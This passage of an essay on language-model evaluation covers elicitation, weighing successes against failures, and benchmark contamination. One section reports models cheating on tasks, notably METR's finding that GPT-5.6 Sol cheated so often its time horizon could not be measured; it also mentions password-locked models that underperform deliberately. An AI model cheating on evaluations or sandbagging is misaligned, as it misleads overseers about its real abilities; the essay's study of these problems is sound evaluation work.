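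To exclude lucky answers, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. In practice, another language model judges the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that this stricter score adds almost nothing on current models. When the researchers raised the token limit, pass@64 moved by more than fifty points, and the stricter score matched it at every limit. Either current models rarely reach the right answer by bad reasoning, or the judge fails to notice when they do.

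Testers can also supply part of the answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version, the models learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other they received only an acknowledgement. The feedback helped most on sets of expert questions and software repairs. A success with feedback shows that a model can find the answer if something else recognizes it. That is enough for a programmer who has a reliable automatic test, but not for someone asking a question that nobody has answered. A tester who knows the answer and rewords the prompt until the model gives it provides similar feedback, usually without recording it.

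A prompt that fixes one failure can cause others. GPT-3 tended to answer nonsense questions as if they made sense, and an early user offered a prompt that had it reply "Yo be real" to them. Ernest Davis tested a version that also allowed "I don't know" and published every example he ran. GPT-3 sometimes said "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. Under METR's guidelines, testers guard against this by developing their prompts on practice tasks and measuring the model on different ones.

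Cheating is a more serious problem, because a model that cheats completes the task without the ability the task is meant to test. AISI reports that every model it has checked for cheating attempted it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

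| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest figure is about the same as that for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the figures robust.

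A run in which the model cheated is poor evidence about whether it could have done the task honestly. METR can count the run as a success, which credits the model with an ability it did not use, or as a failure, which may penalize a model that could have done the work. Leaving these runs out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. It would also inflate the estimate if the model cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise do. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would give better evidence.

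METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### What could show that an ability is absent

If the question is whether any prompt works, a defender of the model can always ask for one more attempt. Gwern, however, will consider whether a model lacks an ability once he has ruled out the usual causes of failure, such as a poor prompt or unlucky sampling. In one experiment he gave GPT-3 examples of parity, the task of saying whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. However many examples he added, the model gave the two answers almost exactly equal probabilities. This is stronger evidence than a list of wrong answers, because unlucky sampling can't explain it, but it applies only to GPT-3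 answering immediately, without writing out steps.

AISI is looking for a similar sign in its measurements of computation. It wants to establish "minimum informative budgets" by raising the token limit until further increases no longer help a model complete harder tasks. If the model still fails at that point, too little computation is no longer a good explanation. McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores can also level off because of a time limit or poor handling of long contexts, so testers have to rule these out too.

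Testers can check their methods on a model whose abilities they already know. METR suggests a "password-locked" model, which is trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. If testers cannot bring out the ability without the password, their failure to find it in another model is weak evidence that it is absent. METR also recommends that a second team try to improve the result significantly.

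Training a model on the task itself is a more forceful way to bring out an ability, but it can also fail. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model might do better using some inhuman strategy than imitating the human demonstrations it was trained on. The paper describes how well elicitation works as "a messy empirical question".

For practical purposes, evaluators can judge that a model lacks a capability without proof if the model falls far short of it. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it fails about half the time, of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or of spreading and surviving on its own. A better prompt might well have raised the estimate, but it would have overturned the judgement only if it had enabled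 the model to carry out far longer projects unaided.

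## The view that one rule should govern both

Ullman rightly warns that a model can pass a test by a shortcut, and Gwern rightly warns that it can fail one because of a poor prompt. Millière and Rathkopf accept both warnings. They regard successes and failures alike as "defeasible" evidence, meaning evidence that further facts can cancel, because a system can succeed without an ability and fail despite having it. Evaluators who check whether a model passed by recalling the answer should therefore also check whether the test itself caused a failure.

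*Representation in large language models* gives an example of a misleading pass. When researchers asked BERT whether one sentence follows from another, it relied on the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This rule correctly predicts that "The man and the dog slept" implies "The dog slept", but it also wrongly predicts that "The dog bit the man" implies "The man bit the dog". Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), cited by van Duijn and colleagues, give an example of a misleading failure. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may be unable to answer a false-belief question in the required format, but it may still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong ones.

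Some writers rely much more on failures. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmark scores have inherent limits, and that questions designed to expose weaknesses, together with studies of models' internals, have produced "strong evidence" that models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. Such questions can be more informative than ordinary ones because a model can't answer them with a shortcut. But they may also trip up a model that has the ability, so testers need to know how often that happens.

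### Three ways for an able model to fail

Millière and Rathkopf divide auxiliary factors into task demands, limited computation and interference between mechanisms.

A task demand is something a test requires that lowers performance but is conceptually separate from the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish removing a demand, which makes a test purer, from making the test easier. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the sums harder, while putting the same sums into a story adds a demand. A demand that people hardly notice may still make a machine fail, as counting through an invented alphabet seems to have done in the dispute over letter puzzles.

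Limited computation explains AISI's results with larger token budgets. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a language model that must answer immediately cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps.

Interference occurs when something else in a system disrupts a method that works. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other get in the way. In small networks that learn clock-face addition, researchers have found several circuits working on the same sum, and an approximate circuit can spoil the answer of a fully general one.

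These factors require different checks. A tester can reword the question to remove a demand, or raise the token limit to allow more computation, but no prompt is sure to stop a competing circuit from interfering. Millière and Rathkopf therefore think the most direct check is to look inside the model. They caution that researchers can find a circuit that contributes little to what the model does.

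They also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", the habit of dismissing a success because the machine's method differs from a person's. They judge a method by whether it is general, so even a strange algorithm counts as competence at addition if it can add any two numbers.

### Asking a model about grammar

A dispute among linguists shows how much a task demand can matter. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models whether sentences were grammatical. The models often answered wrongly, changed their answers and leaned towards "yes". As Millière (2024) recounts in *Language Models as Models of Language*, Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and others then paired the same sentences so that each pair differed in one grammatical point, and checked which sentence in each pair a model assigned the higher probability. Models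 scored at or near the maximum on most constructions, but not on centre embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another, as in "The rat the cat chased escaped". People also scored near chance on those sentences.

Hu and Frank investigated whether the testing method matters more for some models than for others. They tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models were given pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Like Hu and Levy, they either asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, which is the more demanding method, or compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two.

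The second method generally gave higher scores. The Pythia and OLMo models scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing when Hu and Frank asked them the question. Across all the models, larger ones tended to show a smaller gap between the two methods, though the statistical evidence for this was weak for grammar (p = 0.046). The trend was clearer in digit-pattern puzzles and in predicting the last word of a passage. On those two tasks, Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, and the ability appeared earlier with the less demanding method.

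Some test items were public before the models' training ended. Hu and Frank considered this a minor problem, because they were comparing two methods on the same items and did not expect contamination to help one more than the other. That expectation is doubtful for last-word prediction, since a model that has memorized a passage may be better at continuing it than at answering a question about it.

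The remaining task has a different weakness. It used trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. In the less demanding version, a model passed if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. A model that was only guessing would pass about half the time, but it would almost never produce $1.50 unprompted. The small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave strange answers a much higher probability than either. Some of what looks like hidden ability here may therefore be luck. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% under either method.

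Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that applying different standards to people and models leads researchers to overestimate the models. *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* also warns of "double standards" when researchers use methods on models that they cannot use on people, such as directly reading the probability of a sentence. Millière accepts that this method cannot be used on people, but replies that comparing probabilities still shows whether a model is sensitive to a grammatical feature.

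Both sides have a point, because they defend different claims. If the claim is that a model can tell a user whether a sentence is grammatical, answering the question is part of the ability, and a wrong answer counts against the claim. If the claim is that the model has learned the grammar, answering the question is an auxiliary demand. A tester therefore has to state the claim before anyone can say which demands are auxiliary.

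### A rerun with example sentences

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of four versions of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The models had to make "holds" agree with "man" and "are" agree with "keys". They made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds", when "near the cabinet" was left out. With a three-word phrase like that included, they fell below chance in one arrangement, where a singular noun stands between two plurals, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". People in an earlier study also found the longer inner clauses difficult but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models had a shortcoming in recursive processing, which lets people put phrases inside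 other phrases of the same kind.

Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had seen only the bare sentences. According to Millière, when Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a larger language model, several example sentences before each test item, it did better than the people, even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after their training.

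Chinchilla's success is more likely due to the examples than to its size. Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, but so is GPT-3, which Millière notes failed to beat chance in the same condition. Rerunning the original models with examples would be a cleaner test.

The examples might also have taught Chinchilla something new. The people had training too, so this does not make the comparison unfair, but it leaves some doubt about what Chinchilla could do beforehand. Still, a few sentences seem too little to teach nested grammar from nothing. They more plausibly showed the model which of its existing habits to use.

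### How far a failure should lower confidence

*Deflating Deflationism* sets out the usual argument from failure in three steps. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every task for which that ability is sufficient. The model fails one of these tasks. We should therefore become less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes. A tutor might reason this way about a student who does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by other teachers. Perhaps the student has memorized questions that the tutor reuses.

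The argument justifies only a reduction in confidence, and according to the paper, one isolated failure rarely justifies a large reduction. People make isolated mistakes too, and nobody treats these as proof that they lack an ability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although Noah built the ark. Some models make a similar slip with an old riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models have given it even when the story says that the mother has just died. In both cases, a familiar question may trigger a familiar answer too quickly. The paper presents the parallel as suggestive, and it would be much weaker if a model made such slips on most questions.

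Choosing which failures matter is also difficult, because human abilities come with features that may not be essential to them. For example, people usually feel discomfort when they meet evidence against a belief, but it is debatable whether a system must feel discomfort to have beliefs. If the two sides decide which features are essential only after seeing the results, each may choose the definition that suits it.

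The best objection to treating successes and failures alike is that machines may have no gap between competence and performance. Katzir writes that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault" (quoted in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*). *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) develops the point using centre-embedded sentences, which people find harder with each added level of embedding. The difficulty also varies with details such as whether the innermost noun is a pronoun. Limited working memory explains these patterns well in people. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle the same sentences.

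Millière partly agrees. He says that poor prompts and unequal test conditions don't quite match the linguists' distinction, and that competing circuits are a closer parallel. The 2025 paper also addresses a different question, whether language models are good theories of human language.

A tester can do without the disputed distinction and ask whether failure under one set of conditions predicts failure under the conditions she cares about. Lampinen's results with example sentences suggest that, for nested grammar, a model's failure without examples is a poor predictor of how it will do with them. This is true whether or not we call the cause a lack of competence. The objection still has force when nobody has found any condition under which the model succeeds, because calling the model competent would then predict nothing.

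### The likelihood-ratio rule

Evaluators can check both successes and failures without giving them equal weight. The weight of each result depends on how often systems with and without the ability would produce it.

Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a system has the ability. The odds that it has the ability are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose that a system with the ability passes a given item with probability *a*, and a system without it passes with probability *b*. The probability that the system has the ability and passes is *pa*, and the probability that it lacks the ability and passes anyway is (1 − *p*)*b*. After a pass, the new odds are the first divided by the second:

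*pa* / [(1 − *p*)*b*] = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*a*/*b*)

A success therefore multiplies the odds by *a*/*b* and, by the same reasoning, a failure multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). These multipliers are the likelihood ratios of the two results. If *a* equals *b*, both ratios are 1 and the test provides no evidence about the ability.

The percentages in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real benchmark. On an easy new item, 95% of systems with the ability would pass, as would 30% of those without it, by guessing or using a shortcut. On a hard new item, only 30% of systems with the ability would pass, along with 1% of those without it.

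| Item | *a* | *b* | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and new | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 to 1 for the ability | 14 to 1 against |
| Hard and fresh | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 to 1 for the ability | 1.4 to 1 against |

Someone who began at 50% would move to 76% after a success on the easy item and to 7% after a failure. On the hard item, she would move to 97% after a success but only to 41% after a failure. She would be right to give more weight to failures on the easy item and to successes on the hard one.

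A failure counts for more than a success when (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) is greater than *a*/*b*. Multiplying out gives *b* − *b*² > *a* − *a*², or *a*² − *b*² > *a* − *b*. Since *a* is greater than *b*, dividing both sides by *a* − *b* leaves *a* + *b* > 1. So failures count for more on items easy enough that the two pass rates add up to more than 100%, and successes count for more on harder items. For the machine in Ullman's multiplication example, *a* is near 1 and *b* is near 0 on the large sum, so either result would be strong evidence.

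Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds a similar reversal in safety tests, where testers try to draw harmful answers from a model. Suppose they use 520 prompts to decide between some rate of harmful answers and half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, a run with no harmful answers multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77 and a run with exactly one multiplies them by 1.54, so the single harmful answer is stronger evidence. If the higher rate is 2 in 1,000, the multipliers are 0.59 and 1.19, so the run with none is stronger evidence. At 1 in 100, even a run with exactly one harmful answer favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced about five.

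### Adding leaks and obstacles

Contamination and auxiliary factors change the pass rates, so the rule needs a term for each. Let *c* be the leak rate, the probability that a leaked answer lets any system pass, whether or not it has the ability. With probability 1 − *c* there is no leak, and the system passes at its usual rate. The pass rates become:

with the ability: *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

without it: *c* + (1 − *c*)*b*

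A success now has a likelihood ratio of [*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)*b*], which is closer to 1 than *a*/*b*. The failure rates are (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*) and (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*), so 1 − *c* cancels when we divide them, and the likelihood ratio for a failure stays the same. A leak can't explain a failure, so the possibility of leaks is no reason to discount a failure.

Let *e* be the obstacle rate, the probability that something unrelated to the ability makes any system fail. The pass rates are then (1 − *e*)*a* and (1 − *e*)*b*. This time the factor (1 − *e*) cancels in the ratio for a success, which stays at *a*/*b*. The ratio for a failure becomes [1 − (1 − *e*)*a*] / [1 − (1 − *e*)*b*], which is closer to 1 than without obstacles.

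The next table uses an item with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.05. The last row assumes that an obstacle also stops a system that has seen the leaked answer.

| Condition | Pass rate with ability | Pass rate without | Success multiplies odds by | Failure multiplies odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak or obstacle | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.42 |
| *c* = 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.335 | 2.1 | 0.42 |
| *e* = 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.035 | 12 | 0.60 |
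| *c* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 0.65 |

Without the leak, a success is evidence for the ability by 12 to 1, and a failure is evidence against it by 2.4 to 1. With the leak, a success counts for only 2.1 to 1, slightly less than a failure. Successes on this item therefore deserve less weight than failures only if the test has leaked.

Leaks and obstacles also limit how much any single result can shift the odds that a system has the ability. If the leak rate is *c*, systems without the ability pass at least that often, so a success can multiply the odds by at most 1/*c*. When *c* is 0.3, that limit is about 3.3, however hard the question. Likewise, if the obstacle rate *e* is 0.3, a failure can divide the odds by at most about 3.3, however easy the question.

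The most striking results therefore depend most on a low error rate. A leak rate of just 5% cuts the evidential weight of a success on the hard item from 30 to 5.6. An obstacle rate of 5% cuts the weight of a failure on the easy item from 14 to 7.3. A critic who cites a model's failure on a very easy question needs to rule out even uncommon obstacles, just as a company announcing that its model has solved a very hard problem needs to rule out even uncommon leaks.

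Testers can estimate both rates. Suppose a model scores 72% on public items and 60% on fresh ones of equal difficulty. If leaks explain the whole difference, then 0.72 = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.60, and *c* is 0.3. Suppose instead that the model scores 42% in the original format and 60% after the tester removes a suspected obstacle. Then 0.42 = (1 − *e*) × 0.60, and *e* is also 0.3. The second estimate is sound only if the change does not help systems that lack the ability, as offering a choice between two answers would. On a two-choice test, an obstacle may make a model guess rather than always fail, in which case the formula would need adjusting.

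It can therefore be right to give more weight to successes or to failures. But anyone who proposes unequal weights has to justify them by the difficulty of the items and by measured values of *c* and *e*, rather than by a general suspicion that models memorize or that tests are unfair.

### What the rule assumes

The rule treats an ability as something a system either has or lacks, but abilities come in degrees. So *a* and *b* describe two typical systems, and a tester has to specify what each can do. She might estimate *a* from people or models that have shown the ability in other ways, and *b* from a simple program that uses only the suspected shortcut.

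It also assumes that *c* and *e* are the same for systems with and without the ability. Hu and Frank's results count against this for *e*, because the demands they tested generally reduced weaker models' performance more. A tester who measures *e* on a large model and applies it to a small one may excuse too few of the small model's failures. But weak models are also less likely to have the ability. If *e* were 0.1 for systems with the ability and 0.3 for those without it, a success on the item in the last table would multiply the odds by 15, and a failure by 0.48. Both results would be stronger evidence than when *e* is 0.3 for all systems. The leak rate could vary too, if the models most likely to have an ability have also retained the most text.

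Finally, a tester may multiply the ratios for several items only if the items are independent, meaning that once the system's ability is known, the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Items in a benchmark often share a format and a source, so one obstacle or one leak can affect them all.

Suppose a model fails ten items like the one in the table. If each item has a 0.3 probability of being affected by its own separate obstacle, the ten failures together count about 160 to 1 against the model having the ability. If a single obstacle, such as a scoring program that misreads the model's answers, has a 0.3 probability of spoiling all ten items, the failures count only 2.4 to 1 against the model having the ability.

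Shared leaks weaken the evidence even more. If the items leaked separately, ten passes would multiply the odds that the system is able by about 2,100. But if there is a 0.3 probability that one leaked file contains all ten answers, ten passes multiply those odds by only 1.01. An able system that passes 60% of such items would get all ten right without the leak less than 1% of the time, so a perfect score is far more likely to come from the leak.

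## Successes that contamination explained

Some models can recite the tests they are scored on. Researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Baidu, a few solved examples and one problem from HumanEval, a public benchmark of 164 short programming tasks. They let it keep writing after it had answered. It wrote out the next four problems in order, with their official solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original, although none of this text was in the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the model recited 96% of HumanEval in runs like this.

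A model that recites a problem has almost certainly trained on it, but it might have solved the problem anyway. The leak rate *c* depends on how many passes were due to leaked answers, which is harder to find out than whether a leak occurred.

### How answers reach a model

Many benchmarks are on public websites, and developers collect training text from the web, so they can copy a test into the training data without noticing. To help prevent this, every file in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, was given a "canary string", a distinctive marker that developers could search for to exclude the files containing it. The benchmark still got into GPT-4's training data. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* that this method works only if developers know about the marker and choose to act on it.

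A reworded or translated test question in the training data can leak its answer just as an exact copy can. Developers often have a language model paraphrase existing material to produce more training text, and if that material includes a test, the paraphrase contains the answers too.

Training data that merely resembles the test can also inflate scores, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites two studies in which this happened. No test question enters the training data, so this isn't contamination in the strict sense. It is also close to ordinary learning, since students practise on similar problems. The score is misleading only if the improvement doesn't carry over to other problems of the kind the benchmark is meant to cover.

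Finally, a model can find the answer during the test. An agent, which is a model that can run commands and use tools, may search the web or look through the files on the test machine. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this.

The same leak may help one model more than another. *Benchmark Contamination* reports that Kocyigit and colleagues found contamination raised scores about 2.5 times as much in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion. It concludes that leaks can change which model ranks higher. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalyse published results and conclude that contamination seldom changes the ranking.

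### What each detection method misses

Developers most often check for contamination by searching for runs of consecutive words or tokens that occur in both the test and the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 with the training data. The researchers had drawn both sets from one pool, which they had not checked because they assumed it was used only for testing. Removing the leaked questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, depending on how the model had been trained. The proportion of leaked questions is therefore a poor guide to how many points a model gained from them.

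Overlap searches also raise false alarms. *SRPO* (2026) searched for shorter runs of eight tokens and got three matches in a set of 500 maths problems, all of them stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". More seriously, a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can't run one when a developer keeps its training data secret.

A tester who can't see the training data can give a model the start of a test item and check whether it supplies the rest. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 models this way on two public collections of student essays and found no sign of recall. The paper does not claim that the essays were absent from the training data, because a model may benefit from a text that it cannot recite. A model may also complete an item that it has never seen, since the first half of a question may be enough to guess the second.

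*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids that error by counting an item as leaked only if the model writes the whole question and its reference answer with no part of either in the prompt. This rule is less reliable for WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. Four models "recited" 13% to 14% of it, but they may have written the twin of a sentence in the prompt.

The same paper looks for signs that models recall hidden scoring rules. When researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions for harmonizing a tune in the style of Bach, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. The instructions contained no ranges, but the model could have learned them from harmony textbooks, which give standard ranges for each voice. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker provides stronger evidence. They edited tasks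 to contradict a hidden rule, and the related model Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

Comparing a benchmark with an altered version, such as a reworded one, can also reveal contamination. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) ran an automatic contamination check on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on a version that redefined the arithmetic operators. The check flagged the original and gave the new version a score of zero for every model. The paper concludes that memorized text is the only remaining explanation for the difference. This conclusion is too strong, because the new version also has unfamiliar rules and different solutions.

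MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. In the rerun reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Here too, the drops reflect both the loss of familiar answers and any extra difficulty in the changed tasks. Rewording a task can also fail to reveal a leak at all if the model learned the underlying answer and can apply it to the new wording.

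### GPT-4 before and after its cutoff

A model's training data ends at some date, so testers can compare its results on problems it could have seen with its results on problems it probably could not. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 learned mostly from text written before September 2021, and Codeforces, a site that runs programming competitions, has published problems steadily since 2010. By 2023, informal tests had already found that GPT-4 did much worse on recent Codeforces problems than on old ones.

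To test whether new problems were just harder, Roberts and colleagues collected problems up to June 2023 and counted how often each one appeared on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. After allowing for the problems' difficulty ratings, they found that GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared there more often, but only if the problems dated from before the cutoff. If well-known problems were just easier, GPT-4 should also have done better on well-known problems from after the cutoff.

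This is good evidence that leaked solutions helped GPT-4, but it has two weaknesses. Recent problems had less time to spread on GitHub, which makes an association among them harder to detect. GPT-4's training also included a small amount of text from after the cutoff, so it may have seen some of the "unseen" problems. Other researchers found that GPT-4 did much worse on problems from after the cutoff at every level of difficulty, which also counts against the idea that the new problems were merely harder.

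This is difficult to turn into a number of points. The analysis estimates how much the odds of passing rise as a problem becomes more common on GitHub, not the share of GPT-4's passes that depended on a leak. The whole drop at the cutoff would be a fair estimate of the leak's effect only if old and new problems were otherwise alike.

### A matched new test: GSM1k

Testers can write new problems to match the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. OpenAI had published GSM8K in 2021, and by mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. The new set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 problems.

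Annotators working for Scale AI looked at three GSM8K problems and, without using language models, wrote new ones that took a specified number of steps to solve. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. From these, the team chose a final set with answers about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with big numbers.

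The researchers also checked whether the two tests were equally hard. They paid people to pick the odd one out of four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Another group, given 15 minutes, solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both tests, but this is weak evidence because models that old solve few problems from either.

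In the final version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues reported that the worst models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The first version, from May 2024, put the largest drop at 13%, and a summary on Scale AI's website still gives that outdated figure.

Score drops were concentrated in certain model families. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models, whatever their size, did better on the old test than on GSM1k. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k. The leading models of the day, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

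Perhaps the developers of leading models removed test questions from their training data more carefully, or perhaps strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to keep test questions out of the training data for only its largest model.

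The models with the largest drops could still reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size. With a score near 50% on the new problems, a 6-point gap implies a leak rate *c* of about 0.12. Dismissing Phi-2's whole score because the model had probably trained on the test would have been a much larger error than taking the score at face value.

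Zhang and colleagues also tested whether memorization explained the drops. They measured the probability each model gave the text of the GSM8K test, assuming that models give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that gave it a higher probability tended to have larger drops. The paper reports the strength of this relationship as 0.36, which it calls a correlation in one place and a squared correlation in others. It also reports a value of 0.29 for Kendall's τ, a related measure that usually comes out somewhat smaller than a rank correlation, so 0.36 fits better as a correlation. Memorization would then account for about 13% of the variation in how models rank, compared with 36% if 0.36 is the squared correlation.

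Either way, most of the variation has other causes. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but did not assign the test text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with rewards for correct steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these rewards conveyed information about GSM8K solutions without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability and had almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. A matched test detects all of these effects but can't distinguish between them.

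### What recited answers were worth

GSM1k's reassuring result for strong models applies to models from 2024. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* suggests a much larger effect in at least one later model. Its Anti-Hack score is a model's score recalculated with every recited item marked wrong. With this change, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average score over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, and the model drops from first to last among four base models. MiMo-V2.5-Base loses 5.0 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base loses 1.5, and Hy3-preview-Base loses 1.3.

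This calculation assumes that the model would have failed every problem it could recite. The published figures can be used to check that assumption, because they also imply how the model did on the items it did not recite. On GSM8K, it recited 80.1% of the items and scored 17.21% with those marked wrong, so it solved about 86% of the rest (17.21 out of 19.9). The last column of the table applies the same arithmetic to two other tests, including OpenBookQA, which asks elementary science questions.

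| Benchmark | Reported score | Items recited | Score with recited items marked wrong | Score on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 100% (6 of 6) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 85.4% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 80.1% | 17.2% | about 86% |

If the items that the model did not recite were uncontaminated, the leak would have added about 5 points to its GSM8K score rather than 74. But a model that trained on the whole test file may also have learned answers that it failed to write out word for word, and the probe would count those items as unleaked. The leak's contribution therefore lies between 5 and 74 points, and a matched new test would narrow the range. The drop from first place to last has the same weakness, because it depends on giving the model no points for the items it recited.

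### Reworded science questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open language model, and published most of its training data. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the model scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That was 9.6 points more than Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture but different training data. People who looked through the Soofi S data then found reworded GPQA questions in it, in English and in German translation.

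Many benchmarks supply practice questions separately from the test, and the consortium had meant to include reworded versions of the practice questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no practice questions, but the website that hosts it labels its only file "train", and the consortium's software selected files by that label.

During the last part of training, the GPQA score had risen from 32.3% to 43.4%. Nobody noticed anything wrong, because other scores were also rising fast. HumanEval rose by 18.3 points, and the science and maths part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 9. So the leak could have caused all 11 points of the GPQA rise or hardly any. Training the model again without the reworded questions would show how much the leak contributed.

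The consortium dropped GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared, and the ranking stayed the same. Soofi S's lead over Nemotron on the English average shrank from 1.8 points (as reported by gmagazine) to 0.6, though the recalculation also left out some other tests. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, tested the model on questions it had kept private and confirmed the results, but it has an interest in the outcome.

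To prevent a repeat, the consortium now checks its training data for phrases that match test questions. This check can miss reworded questions, which caused the original problem.

The consortium also disclosed a mistake that had hidden the model's ability. On 500 competition maths problems, its test program cut off long solutions before they reached an answer, and Soofi S scored 9.8%. With a higher length limit and without the faulty stopping rule, it scored 79.4%. The difference of about 70 points is several times what the leak can have added on GPQA.

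### SWE-bench Verified, wrong in both directions

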